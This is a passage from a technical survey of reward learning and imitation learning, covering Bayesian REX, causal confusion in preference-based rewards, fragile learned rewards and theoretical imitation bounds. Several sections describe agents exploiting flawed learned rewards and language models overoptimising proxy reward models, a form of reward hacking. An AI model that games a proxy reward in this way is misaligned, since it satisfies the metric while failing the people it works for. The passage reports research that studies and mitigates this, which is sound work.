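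An autoencoder can also lose information that the reward depends on. In Pong, a conventional autoencoder sometimes almost erased the ball from the reconstructed frame, because its training penalises pixel errors and the ball covers very few pixels. If two frames with the ball in different places have the same features, no reward based on those features can distinguish a save from a miss. Tucker and colleagues designed an autoencoder that reproduced the ball much more sharply.

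The Enduro scores don't show whether the reward or the policy was at fault, because both changed throughout training. In a grid, a researcher could find out by planning exactly with the final reward.

Later work overcame this obstacle partly by using different data. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations before any agent trains on it. This makes reward learning a classification problem on a fixed dataset and avoids alternating between training the classifier and training the agent.

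### Bayesian REX samples only the last layer

T-REX returns a single reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, extended it to a posterior. Their method, Bayesian REX, supplied the reward samples for the PG-BROIL experiments. On Atari it has four steps:

1. Train a network to describe each frame with 64 features. Its training tasks are to predict the action between two frames, the next frame and the time between two frames, to reconstruct the frame itself, and to rank the demonstrations correctly.
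2. Freeze the features φ and write the reward as a weighted sum, *R*(*s*) = **w**·φ(*s*).
3. Add up the features along each demonstration τ to get a list of totals, Φ(τ).
4. Sample the weights **w** by MCMC, using the standard preference model with **w**·Φ(τ) as the return of each demonstration.

Each proposal needs only one dot product per demonstration. Using the 66 pairs from twelve ranked demonstrations, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. The posterior also makes policies easy to evaluate. A program measures a policy's average feature totals once and can then calculate the policy's return under every sampled reward, much as it can with occupancies in a tabular environment.

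This speed depends on the frozen features, which also limit what the posterior can represent. The samples all use the same features and differ only in how they weight them. If pretraining gave red and white cells the same 64 numbers, all 100,000 rewards would value them equally, just as in the example with one feature. The posterior is conditional on the features being good enough, and its width doesn't show whether they are.

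The learned rewards were nevertheless useful. The table gives average game scores over 30 runs. The agents never saw the score.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
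| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

In every game, the agent that planned for the mean reward beat the best demonstration. GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, scored below 1 in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest when given ten demonstrations about as good as the best one. This contrast suggests that the rankings contributed a great deal, since the learner can infer from them the direction in which play improves.

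Brown and colleagues also compared Bayesian REX with ordinary Bayesian IRL on small random grids. With more than five ranked but imperfect demonstrations, Bayesian REX did about as well as Bayesian IRL did with the same number of optimal ones. The grids had low-dimensional reward features, so the comparison tested the value of rankings but not of the pretraining.

### When doing nothing looks good

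A posterior is supposed to let users detect when a policy exploits a gap in the data. Brown and colleagues tested this with policies that never do anything useful. In Beam Rider, such a policy survives until the emulator times out after 99,994 steps, so it scores very well under any reward that adds a little for each step. In Breakout, the policy never releases the ball.

| Game | Policy | Predicted mean return | Predicted 5th percentile | True score |
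|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained, best of four | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained, worst of four | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| | Partly trained, best of four | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| | Plans for the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing has the highest predicted mean, but its 5th percentile shows the risk. In Breakout, checking the 5th percentile would mislead a cautious user, because the policy with by far the best true score has the worst 5th percentile, while doing nothing looks safer than the weakest policy that plays.

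Brown and colleagues attribute the low figure for the best policy to the demonstrations, which scored at most 32 points and never reached the upper rows of bricks, so the data did not rule out that hitting those bricks was bad. Similarly, in the 100-grid comparison, the truly optimal policy looked risky even under a correct posterior. In Breakout, adding one more ranked trajectory from each of the two unusual policies corrected both predictions, raising the 5th percentile to 289.1 for the high-scoring policy and lowering it to −13.5 for the policy that did nothing.

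The remedy worked because the researchers already suspected what was wrong and could check the true score. It also needs features that distinguish the two policies, since new rankings change only the weights.

### Pong and Space Invaders without a reference posterior

QVIRL trains its features and its posterior together, directly from pixels. On Atari, Bajgar and colleagues gave each method 20 expert trajectories, then measured its game score and the log-probability it assigned to the expert's actions in held-out recordings.

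| Method | Pong score | Pong log-probability | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.8 | 597 ± 48 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.4 | 740 ± 31 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.8 | 658 ± 34 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.1 | 701 ± 42 | −5.2 |

IQ-Learn, a method that learns a single Q-function, scored about as well as QVIRL in both games. Behavioural cloning nearly matched them in Pong without learning any reward. A good score in these games is therefore weak evidence about the reward and no evidence about the width of the posterior.

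QVIRL predicted the held-out actions best, but the comparison is uneven. Its formula moves the probabilities closer together when the Q-values are uncertain, which avoids large penalties for confident mistakes. The other methods' figures come from a single set of Q-values or classifier outputs. The table also omits a simple benchmark, choosing uniformly among six joystick actions. If the figures are averages per action, as in the paper's tests on control tasks, this benchmark would score −1.8, better than every method in either game.

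Even good action predictions wouldn't show that the learned reward is correct, as AVRIL's results on the small grids showed. It is also unclear how QVIRL's uncertainty behaves on unfamiliar screens. In a table, a Bayesian learner compares the reward of every cell with the prior. In continuous environments, QVIRL makes this comparison only for the recorded moves and any extra states the user supplies. Elsewhere, the network alone determines the width of the posterior, which can generalise wrongly too. Bajgar and colleagues recommend training on extra states for this reason.

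These results soften the conclusion from 2018, because IQ-Learn and QVIRL now reach high scores in two Atari games from demonstrations alone. But the tests did not include adversarial IRL or Enduro.

### High test accuracy and a useless policy

The learners in the previous experiments had little data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) asked whether plenty of data would solve the problem. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They generated 52,326 preferences from the true reward, trained a small network on them, and tested it on 1,770 further comparisons. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps and with three random seeds.

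| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, agent trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, agent trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned return, agent trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, agent trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

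The last two rows help show, without an exact planner, whether the error lies in the learned reward or in its optimisation. In all three tasks, the agent trained on the true reward scored lower under the learned reward than the agent trained on the learned reward, so the learned reward favours the bad behaviour. If the only problem had been poor optimisation, the agent trained on the true reward might have scored higher.

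The feeding task shows how this happens. In the recordings, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Let *d* be the spoon's distance in centimetres in front of the mouth, so *d* is negative behind it. The correct reward is −|*d*|, but the wrong reward −*d* gives the same result in every comparison in which the spoon stays in front. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is −10 and the wrong one is +10. The network learned something close to the wrong reward, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

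In a tabular test, a researcher could list both rewards as candidates and give each a probability of one half. Recordings from the front wouldn't change those probabilities, so a cautious planner would keep the spoon at the mouth. The network in this experiment returned only one reward, and a researcher couldn't tell from its test accuracy that another existed.

Tien and colleagues then varied the set-up:

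- **Irrelevant inputs.** In the reaching task, removing joint angles and speeds from the reward network's input greatly improved the policy. With them, the network had learned a slight association between speed and reward, and the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could.
- **Noisy preferences.** Errors in the labels made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. A reward with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to a worse policy than one trained on less data with 98.5%.
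- **Missing information.** When the reward network couldn't see the food, the robot brought an empty spoon to the mouth and success fell from 97% to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so this information was essential for learning the reward but not for acting on it.
- **A complicated concept.** More data and larger networks didn't solve the scratching task. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch.

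They also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, after removing differences due to scale and potential shaping. Noisy labels made the learned reward look closer to the true one on the states in the preference data, but further from it on the states that the trained agent visited. A distance between rewards therefore depends on which states it is measured on, and a small distance on the training data can hide the failure.

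In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues penalised the agent for leaving the training data, using another learned network to estimate how far it had strayed. The result was even worse, because the agent could now exploit errors in the penalty as well.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the same problem to CoinRun, a game where agents can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin because the coin was always on the right during training. But CoinRun agents train on the correct reward, so learning a correct reward would not prevent every failure of this kind.

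### Training a new agent on an old reward

Many methods alternate between training an agent on the current reward and collecting preferences about what the agent does. Researchers then usually report how well that agent performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. If the reward describes the task, the new agent should do about as well as the original.

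Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They collected 2,000 preferences in each run but varied how long the original agent trained, from one million to eight million total steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. As the original agents trained longer, they performed better, as expected, but the new agents performed worse.

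The preference data may explain this. With eight million steps, the original agent ran well for most of training, so most comparisons were between two good runs. With one million steps, the data covered bad, middling and good runs more evenly. A new agent starts with random movements, and a reward trained mostly on good runs gives it poor guidance. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because they didn't vary the mix of data while keeping the training time fixed.

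The policy can thus work even when the reward doesn't. During joint training, new preferences can correct the reward each time the agent finds a flaw in it, so the agent's good behaviour partly reflects the sequence of rewards it was trained on, whereas the frozen reward is only the last of them.

### The same failure in a finite grid

McKinney and colleagues also found the failure in a 20 by 20 grid, where a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside room. The true reward favours staying inside. The reward network received only the identity of the current cell, so the failure could not come from misinterpreted images. They solved for the new agent's policy directly from the model, using a slightly randomised version of optimal choice, so poor planning could not explain a bad result either.

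With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original agent, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same in both cases, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the difference.

The grid is small enough to inspect the cause directly. The original agent mostly stayed inside, so the preferences contained little information about the outside room, and single networks gave some outside cells very high rewards. A planner finds the highest such error wherever it is. If 200 unfamiliar cells have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest error is about 2.7 on average, and a new agent would prefer that cell to a good one with a reward of 2. Averaging five networks reduces the highest error to about 1.2,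 so the agent would choose the good cell.

Averaging works in this example because the errors are independent. It wouldn't remove a shared error, such as a high reward for holding the spoon behind the patient's head. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes ensembles as a common way to reduce over-optimisation of the reward models used for language models.

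A reward table wouldn't have these random peaks, because training never changes the entry for a cell that doesn't appear in the data. But a table could still fail. All the fragments in this experiment have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward of every visited cell doesn't change any preference. If that constant puts the visited cells below the starting value of the unvisited ones, a new agent will head for the outside room. McKinney and colleagues didn't test a table, so we can't tell from the grid experiment how much of the damage came from the network.

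Some problems with learned rewards don't depend on high-dimensional observations. Missing data about part of the environment can mislead a new agent even in a grid of 400 cells. Strong optimisation can also lower the true return even when planning is exact and rewards are stored in a table, as it did in about a fifth of the cases that Karwowski and colleagues tested. Learned features add the risk of merging states that a person would distinguish. A network also produces a definite reward for every state, including states about which its training data gave no information.

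A small grid can also hide a failure. Longer training of the original agent harmed the new agents in HalfCheetah, but not in a 10 by 10 grid with one goal. McKinney and colleagues suggest that performance doesn't decline gradually in such a simple environment because an agent either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or explores too little and fails completely. The distance between the learned and true rewards in the grid started to grow after 400,000 steps, but this had no visible effect on the new agents.

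More recent evidence is mostly encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward and corrects it with feedback. New agents trained from scratch on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar control and a pandemic. But in the blood-sugar task, the new agent performed worse when trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. They recommend using the same number of steps for both, but this would rule out training a stronger agent later, which is one of the main uses of a learned reward.

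### Optimising against a gold model

Researchers can't write down a true reward for a language model's answers, and human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

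They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised and original models, which for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* for the square root of this divergence, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

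$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it shrinks (this β is unrelated to the demonstrator's reliability). Both depend on the method and the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-*n*, for example, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5, when the sampler picks from about 1,400 answers. It then falls and would return to its starting level at *d* = 5, although that would require about 200 billion answers. The proxy score rises throughout.

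Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. This makes the fit more convincing than one chosen with all the data in view. They also found that:

- larger proxies led to higher gold scores;
- with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance;
- a larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence;
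- a penalty on the divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

The shape of the curve is evidence about the proxy's errors. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. Since it does fall, the errors must have some other structure. One possible explanation is that the proxy generalises wrongly, because strong optimisation selects answers unlike those in the training data.

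The gold model plays the same part as the true reward in a grid, with two differences. Nobody can compute the best possible answers under it, so Gao and colleagues could measure how the score rose and fell but not the regret. The proxies also had the same architecture as the gold model, so they may have generalised more like it than like people. If so, the experiment would understate the problem.

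*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula still fitted well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, which plays the same role here as the paved cell. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less.

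There is still little evidence from human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic judges, because people can't score a model continuously during training. Its own "non-synthetic" test also relied on a model, GPT-4o, to imitate human judges.

### How much optimisation the data can support

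Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*, the possible gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Their derivation uses what is in effect a table. Every possible answer has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Since *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, the learner knows nothing about the rest and can expect only an average reward from them. The best it can do is pick the best answer it has information about, and the highest of 2*M* normal draws lies at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*M*)) above the average. A separate argument shows that a policy within divergence *K* of the original can't gain more than σ√(2*K*).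 Both limits apply, so the smaller one counts. (The full version also includes the chance that an answer suits the current prompt.)

Adding data therefore increases reward slowly. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log *M* by only 25%. The allowed divergence should also grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, since optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation and beat the alternatives they tried. A model with no generalisation between answers therefore describes well how the gains grow in networks that do generalise. But it describes the best achievable gain and doesn't predict which bad answers a particular proxy will overrate.

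Test accuracy doesn't predict this for language models either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that are language models and give their verdicts in words. On a fixed test set, models that reasoned before judging agreed with the gold model more often than models that answered directly. But when the researchers trained writing models against them, the reward models that answered directly usually led to better writing by the gold model's standard. Some half-trained reward models also led to better writing than the fully trained versions. A developer who chose by test accuracy could easily have picked the wrong reward model.

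## Guarantees that change with the number of states and the kind of actions

A theorem applies to every environment that meets its conditions, so it could extend a result from a small testbed to a large environment, which an experiment on 100 grids can't do by itself. The theorem is only useful there if the error it allows is smaller than the largest possible error. Many well-known bounds on imitation and reward learning don't meet this requirement in large environments, because they grow with the number of states.

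### How one mistake leads to others

Behavioural cloning learns from states the expert visited, and its own mistakes take it elsewhere. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors compound, giving a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the horizon *H*, the number of steps in an episode. Suppose each step is worth up to 1 point, the learner errs with probability ε at each step, and its first mistake costs it every remaining point. Its expected loss is then

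$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \min\{H,\; \varepsilon H^2\}$$

With ε = 0.001, the loss is 0.055 points over 10 steps and 4.9 points over 100, so making the episode ten times as long makes the loss 89 times as large. The loss is far smaller if the learner can recover from a mistake. In the puddle grid, for example, a robot that bumps into a wall only wastes a step.

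Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several episodes of interaction, moving slowly from the expert's policy to the learned one. This gave stronger guarantees and better results in a kart-racing game and a Mario game.

Ross and Bagnell's analysis left open whether the square comes from behavioural cloning or from the problem itself. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out that cloning makes no mistakes in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example after a single demonstration. They therefore built a harder example in which no method can avoid the square.

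### From 64 cells to 2⁴⁰⁰ images

Rajaraman and colleagues studied tabular environments in which the expert may act differently at each time step. With *N* demonstrations from a deterministic expert, the learner copies the expert wherever it can, so it can only go wrong in a state that no demonstration reached at that step. If the expert reaches a state with probability *p*, all *N* demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The product *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ is never more than 4/(9*N*), whatever *p* is. Adding this up over the states bounds ε, and the formula above then gives

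$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \frac{4\,|S|\,H^2}{9N}$$

For episodes of 20 steps, where the learner can lose at most 20 points, the bound requires the following numbers of demonstrations:

| Environment | States | To promise a loss below 20 | To promise a loss of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 grid | 64 | 569 | 11,378 |
| 64 by 64 grid | 4,096 | 36,409 | 728,178 |
| Black-and-white images, 20 by 20 pixels | 2⁴⁰⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹²² |

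The bound is uninformative when there are fewer demonstrations than the third column gives, which happens even in small experiments. In the 100-grid comparison, the learners had five demonstrations of five steps each. For data of that size the bound is 142 points, although only 5 are at stake. The reference method still scored about three quarters of the way from random to optimal, so an uninformative bound is not evidence that a method will fail.

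The lower bound is more serious for the image space. In Rajaraman and colleagues' example, the expert's action always leads to a state drawn at random, many of the states are rare, and every other action leads to a dead end without reward. A learner in an unfamiliar state has to guess, and every method loses an amount proportional to |*S*|*H*²/*N* in some environment of this kind. Asking the expert for advice during the *N* episodes doesn't help, because a learner that departs from the advice reaches a dead end, where there is nothing left to learn. So for images, no method can guarantee a useful result without assuming something about how the images are related.

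Tabular testbeds usually give the learner the transition probabilities, which helps. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that copies the expert in familiar states and, in the rest, picks a policy whose visits match those in a held-out half of the demonstrations. Its loss grows at most in proportion to |*S*|*H*³ᐟ²/*N*, an improvement by a factor of √*H*, or about 4.5 for 20 steps. No method can do better than |*S*|*H*/*N* in general. Knowing the transition probabilities thus reduces the effect of the horizon, but both bounds still grow in proportion to the number of states.

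### Counting policies instead of states

A neural network, unlike a table, generalises from one state to another. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra gave a guarantee for such learners that depends on the number of policies they can represent. Its main version makes four assumptions:

- the learner chooses from a finite set of policies, Π, which includes the expert's;
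- it chooses the policy that makes the demonstrated actions most probable;
- the expert is deterministic;
- the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and *R*.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's return then falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. Earlier proofs counted the steps on which the learner errs and assumed each error could lose up to *H* points. Foster and colleagues count a whole episode as wrong if the learner's policy disagrees with the expert's anywhere in it. Until the first disagreement, both policies visit the same states, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting. An error rate measured on demonstrations therefore also applies to the learner's own episodes, and a wrong episode loses at most *R* points.

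An 8 by 8 grid with four moves has 4⁶⁴ deterministic policies that ignore the time step, but the natural logarithm of that number, ln |Π|, is only 88.7. With 95% confidence, the learner loses at most 739/*N* of the total reward. As a share of *H*, the tabular bound is 569/*N* for 20 steps and 28,444/*N* for 1,000 steps. Part of the improvement over the tabular bound comes from assuming that the expert ignores the time step. Without that assumption, ln |Π| is *H* times larger, and the bound on lost reward again grows with *H*² whenever every step carries reward.

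For images, the new bound helps only if the set of policies is much smaller than a table would allow. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(32 million) policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. This figure doesn't depend on the number of possible images, but the bound still gives no useful guarantee with fewer than 177 million demonstrations. Experiments can still test its prediction that longer episodes shouldn't make imitation worse if the total reward and the difficulty of the expert's policy stay fixed.

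Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, scaling the rewards so that the total didn't grow with episode length. The loss stayed about the same as the episodes got longer. In a third task, a language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. The loss grew with the horizon in this task, which they explain by longer strings needing a more complex expert.

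The imitators had the same network architecture as the experts, so the first assumption held by design, as in the matched tests of reward learning. If no policy in the set can match the expert, the bound can include a term proportional to *RH* times the smallest achievable error rate, which makes the bound depend on the horizon again.

The guarantee is also weaker when the expert chooses actions at random, as the Boltzmann demonstrator does. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that, in the tabular setting, the average loss relative to such an expert still falls almost in proportion to 1/*N*. For general sets of policies, the bound of Foster and colleagues falls only as 1/√*N*, and they prove that no guarantee that holds with high probability can improve on this. They suspect that the faster average rate is an artefact of the tabular setting. A researcher who measured the rate in a grid could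 therefore overestimate the benefit of more data elsewhere.

### Why continuous actions are different

In a grid, the learner either picks the expert's move or it doesn't. A robot that sets a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, even if it is always within a hundredth of a degree. By the measure that Foster and colleagues use, every episode then counts as wrong, and the guarantee does not rule out the learner losing all the reward.

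Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even when the expert and the environment are deterministic and smooth, and the effects of disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when the expert is steering and when nobody is. The result applies to a learner that doesn't know the dynamics, has only the demonstrations, and must return a "simple" policy, meaning one that depends smoothly on the current state and adds the same noise, if any, in every state.

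In the problems they construct, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to a small amount proportional to ε_N, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. Yet for every method that returns a simple policy, there is a problem in the family where the cost of running that policy is at least

$$C \min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_N,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

Here *C* is a constant, *L* limits how fast the policy's actions can change with the state, and *M* limits the policy's curvature. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

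The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, and near the resting point the demonstrations vary only the second. Let *a* be the learner's response to an error of 1 in the first coordinate. If the learner copies the expert correctly in the second coordinate, then for one choice of constants each step multiplies the error by

$$1.5 + a \;\text{ in one system,} \qquad -0.875 + a \;\text{ in the other.}$$

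An expert who knows the system chooses *a* = −1.5 or *a* = 0.875, which removes the error at once. The learner can't tell which applies. The factors that multiply the error at each step in the two cases always differ by 2.375, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more, and 50 steps at that rate multiply the error more than 5,000 times. If the initial error shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, the learner needs over 5,000 times as many demonstrations to make up for those 50 steps.

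Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Copying the expert in the second coordinate cancels the link between the coordinates that kept one of the systems stable. Simchowitz and colleagues saw this in an experiment on their constructed system. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policy performed worse when run. Random actions performed better than every learned policy.

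There are several ways out:

- A learner that knows the dynamics can restrict itself to policies that stabilise the true system.
- If the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around its usual path, they show how it corrects errors. The loss of behavioural cloning then grows only in proportion to the horizon.
- A less simple policy can hedge. In the example above, alternating between −1.5 and 0.875 removes the error within two steps in either system.

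Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise, and action chunking, which commits to several actions at a time, are popular robotics methods that also give up simplicity. Both reduced the problem in the experiment. But if the system is unstable when left alone and has enough dimensions, no policy can avoid exponential growth.

### How the results fit together

| | Rajaraman and colleagues | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
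|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Finite table | Expert's policy in a known set | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics |
| Can the learner match the expert exactly? | Yes, in states it has seen | Yes, with enough data | Practically never |
| Loss as the horizon grows | Quadratic | Constant if the total reward is fixed, linear if every step carries reward | Exponential in the worst case, for simple policies |

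The theorems are compatible because they cover different cases. Foster and colleagues show that errors needn't compound when the learner can reproduce whole episodes exactly, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that they can compound when it can't. Rounding the actions to a finite list would satisfy the first theorem, but it introduces small errors that the dynamics can amplify. Continuous actions don't always lead to compounding errors, since the simulated walker has continuous actions and its loss didn't grow with the horizon.

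Turning a robot task into a grid removes this kind of failure from the test, because moves in a grid are right or wrong and the learner usually knows the transition probabilities. In the original task, learning a reward first doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers IRL when the learner has only the demonstrations and returns a simple policy.

### Estimating every reward that fits

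A guarantee for IRL needs a definition of success, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Theorists often take the target to be the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

In a fully known table, the optimality test from policy iteration turns this definition into linear inequalities in the reward. An 8 by 8 grid with four moves has 192 of them, one for each alternative move in each cell, and a computer can test any candidate by solving one linear system. The expensive part is finding out how the environment works. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a learner that can ask a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. To estimate the set to within an error ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of requests must grow at least in proportion to

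$$\frac{H^3\,|S|\,|A|}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + |S|\right)$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions. The number of states appears twice. The learner has to examine every state, and for each action there it has to estimate a distribution over all the possible next states. Going from an 8 by 8 grid to a 16 by 16 grid raises the requirement about 15 times for δ = 0.05, and doubling the horizon raises it 8 times. A survey of earlier work in *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports that an algorithm called US-IRL matches this lower bound, so better algorithms can't remove the dependence on the number of states.

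A simulator that can be queried freely is a strong assumption. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that theory was lacking even for standard settings such as learning from a fixed set of expert trajectories. In that setting, the data may not determine the feasible set. If every demonstration in the puddle grid goes along the bottom and the learner doesn't know where the other moves lead, it can't tell whether a reward in the centre would have changed the expert's path.

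According to the same survey, later work therefore estimates a subset and a superset of the feasible set instead. The subset contains only rewards that fit whatever effects the unseen moves have, and the superset contains every reward consistent with the data. These are the tightest such sets a learner can recover from the data.

### Grading rewards instead

A reward is either in the feasible set or outside it. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves that no method can learn this set efficiently when the state space is large, even under a strong structural assumption. It proposes instead to measure how compatible a candidate reward is with the demonstrations by the expert's regret under that reward, which is the gap between the best possible return and the expert's return.

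If the expert goes along the bottom of the puddle grid, four candidates give:

| Candidate reward | Best return | Expert's return | Gap | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 | Yes |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| True, except that the puddle gives +0.1 | 0.819 | 0.729 | 0.09 | No |
| True, except that the goal gives −1 | 0 | −0.729 | 0.729 | No |

The feasible set rejects both of the last two candidates, although the expert's route is nearly optimal under one and very poor under the other. With a threshold of 0.1, the learner would accept the first three. This makes IRL a classification problem in which the user supplies a reward and the learner classifies it as compatible enough or not.

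The gap also works for imperfect demonstrators. In the two-route example, a person with β = 1 takes the long route on 12% of trips when the red cell carries a penalty of 1. Their gap under the true reward is 0.24, so the feasible set would exclude that reward. Under the false penalty of 10, the gap would be 6.2.

Grading doesn't remove the ambiguity, since a reward of zero everywhere still gets a perfect score. But it requires the learner to estimate only two returns for each candidate reward, instead of judging the expert's action in every state. The 2024 paper uses this in an algorithm called CATY-IRL. In a class of environments called linear MDPs, the amount of data CATY-IRL needs doesn't depend on the number of states. The paper gives no matching lower bound for that class, and it leaves fixed datasets, suboptimal experts and more general environments to future work.

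### What a linear MDP assumes about features

In a linear MDP, each state and action has a list of *d* known features, φ(*s*, *a*), and both the transition probabilities and the reward are linear in them:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\mu(s'), \qquad R(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$$

The Q-values of every policy are therefore also linear in the features, so the learner can describe them with *d* numbers however many states there are. This assumption is much stronger than a linear reward, because two situations with the same features must have both the same reward and the same probabilities of leading to each next state. If the only feature records whether a cell is paved, the theory assumes that red and white cells don't differ. The features also have to be right before learning starts, which a network trained on images can't guarantee.

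The linear MDP condition does not always help. Any tabular environment meets it if every state-action pair has its own feature, but an 8 by 8 grid with four moves then takes 256 features. If every move succeeds with certainty, the grid needs at least 64 features. Each of the 64 cells is the certain outcome of some move, which gives 64 linearly independent distributions, and *d* features can produce at most *d* of these. By the same argument, a deterministic video game needs at least as many features as it has reachable states.

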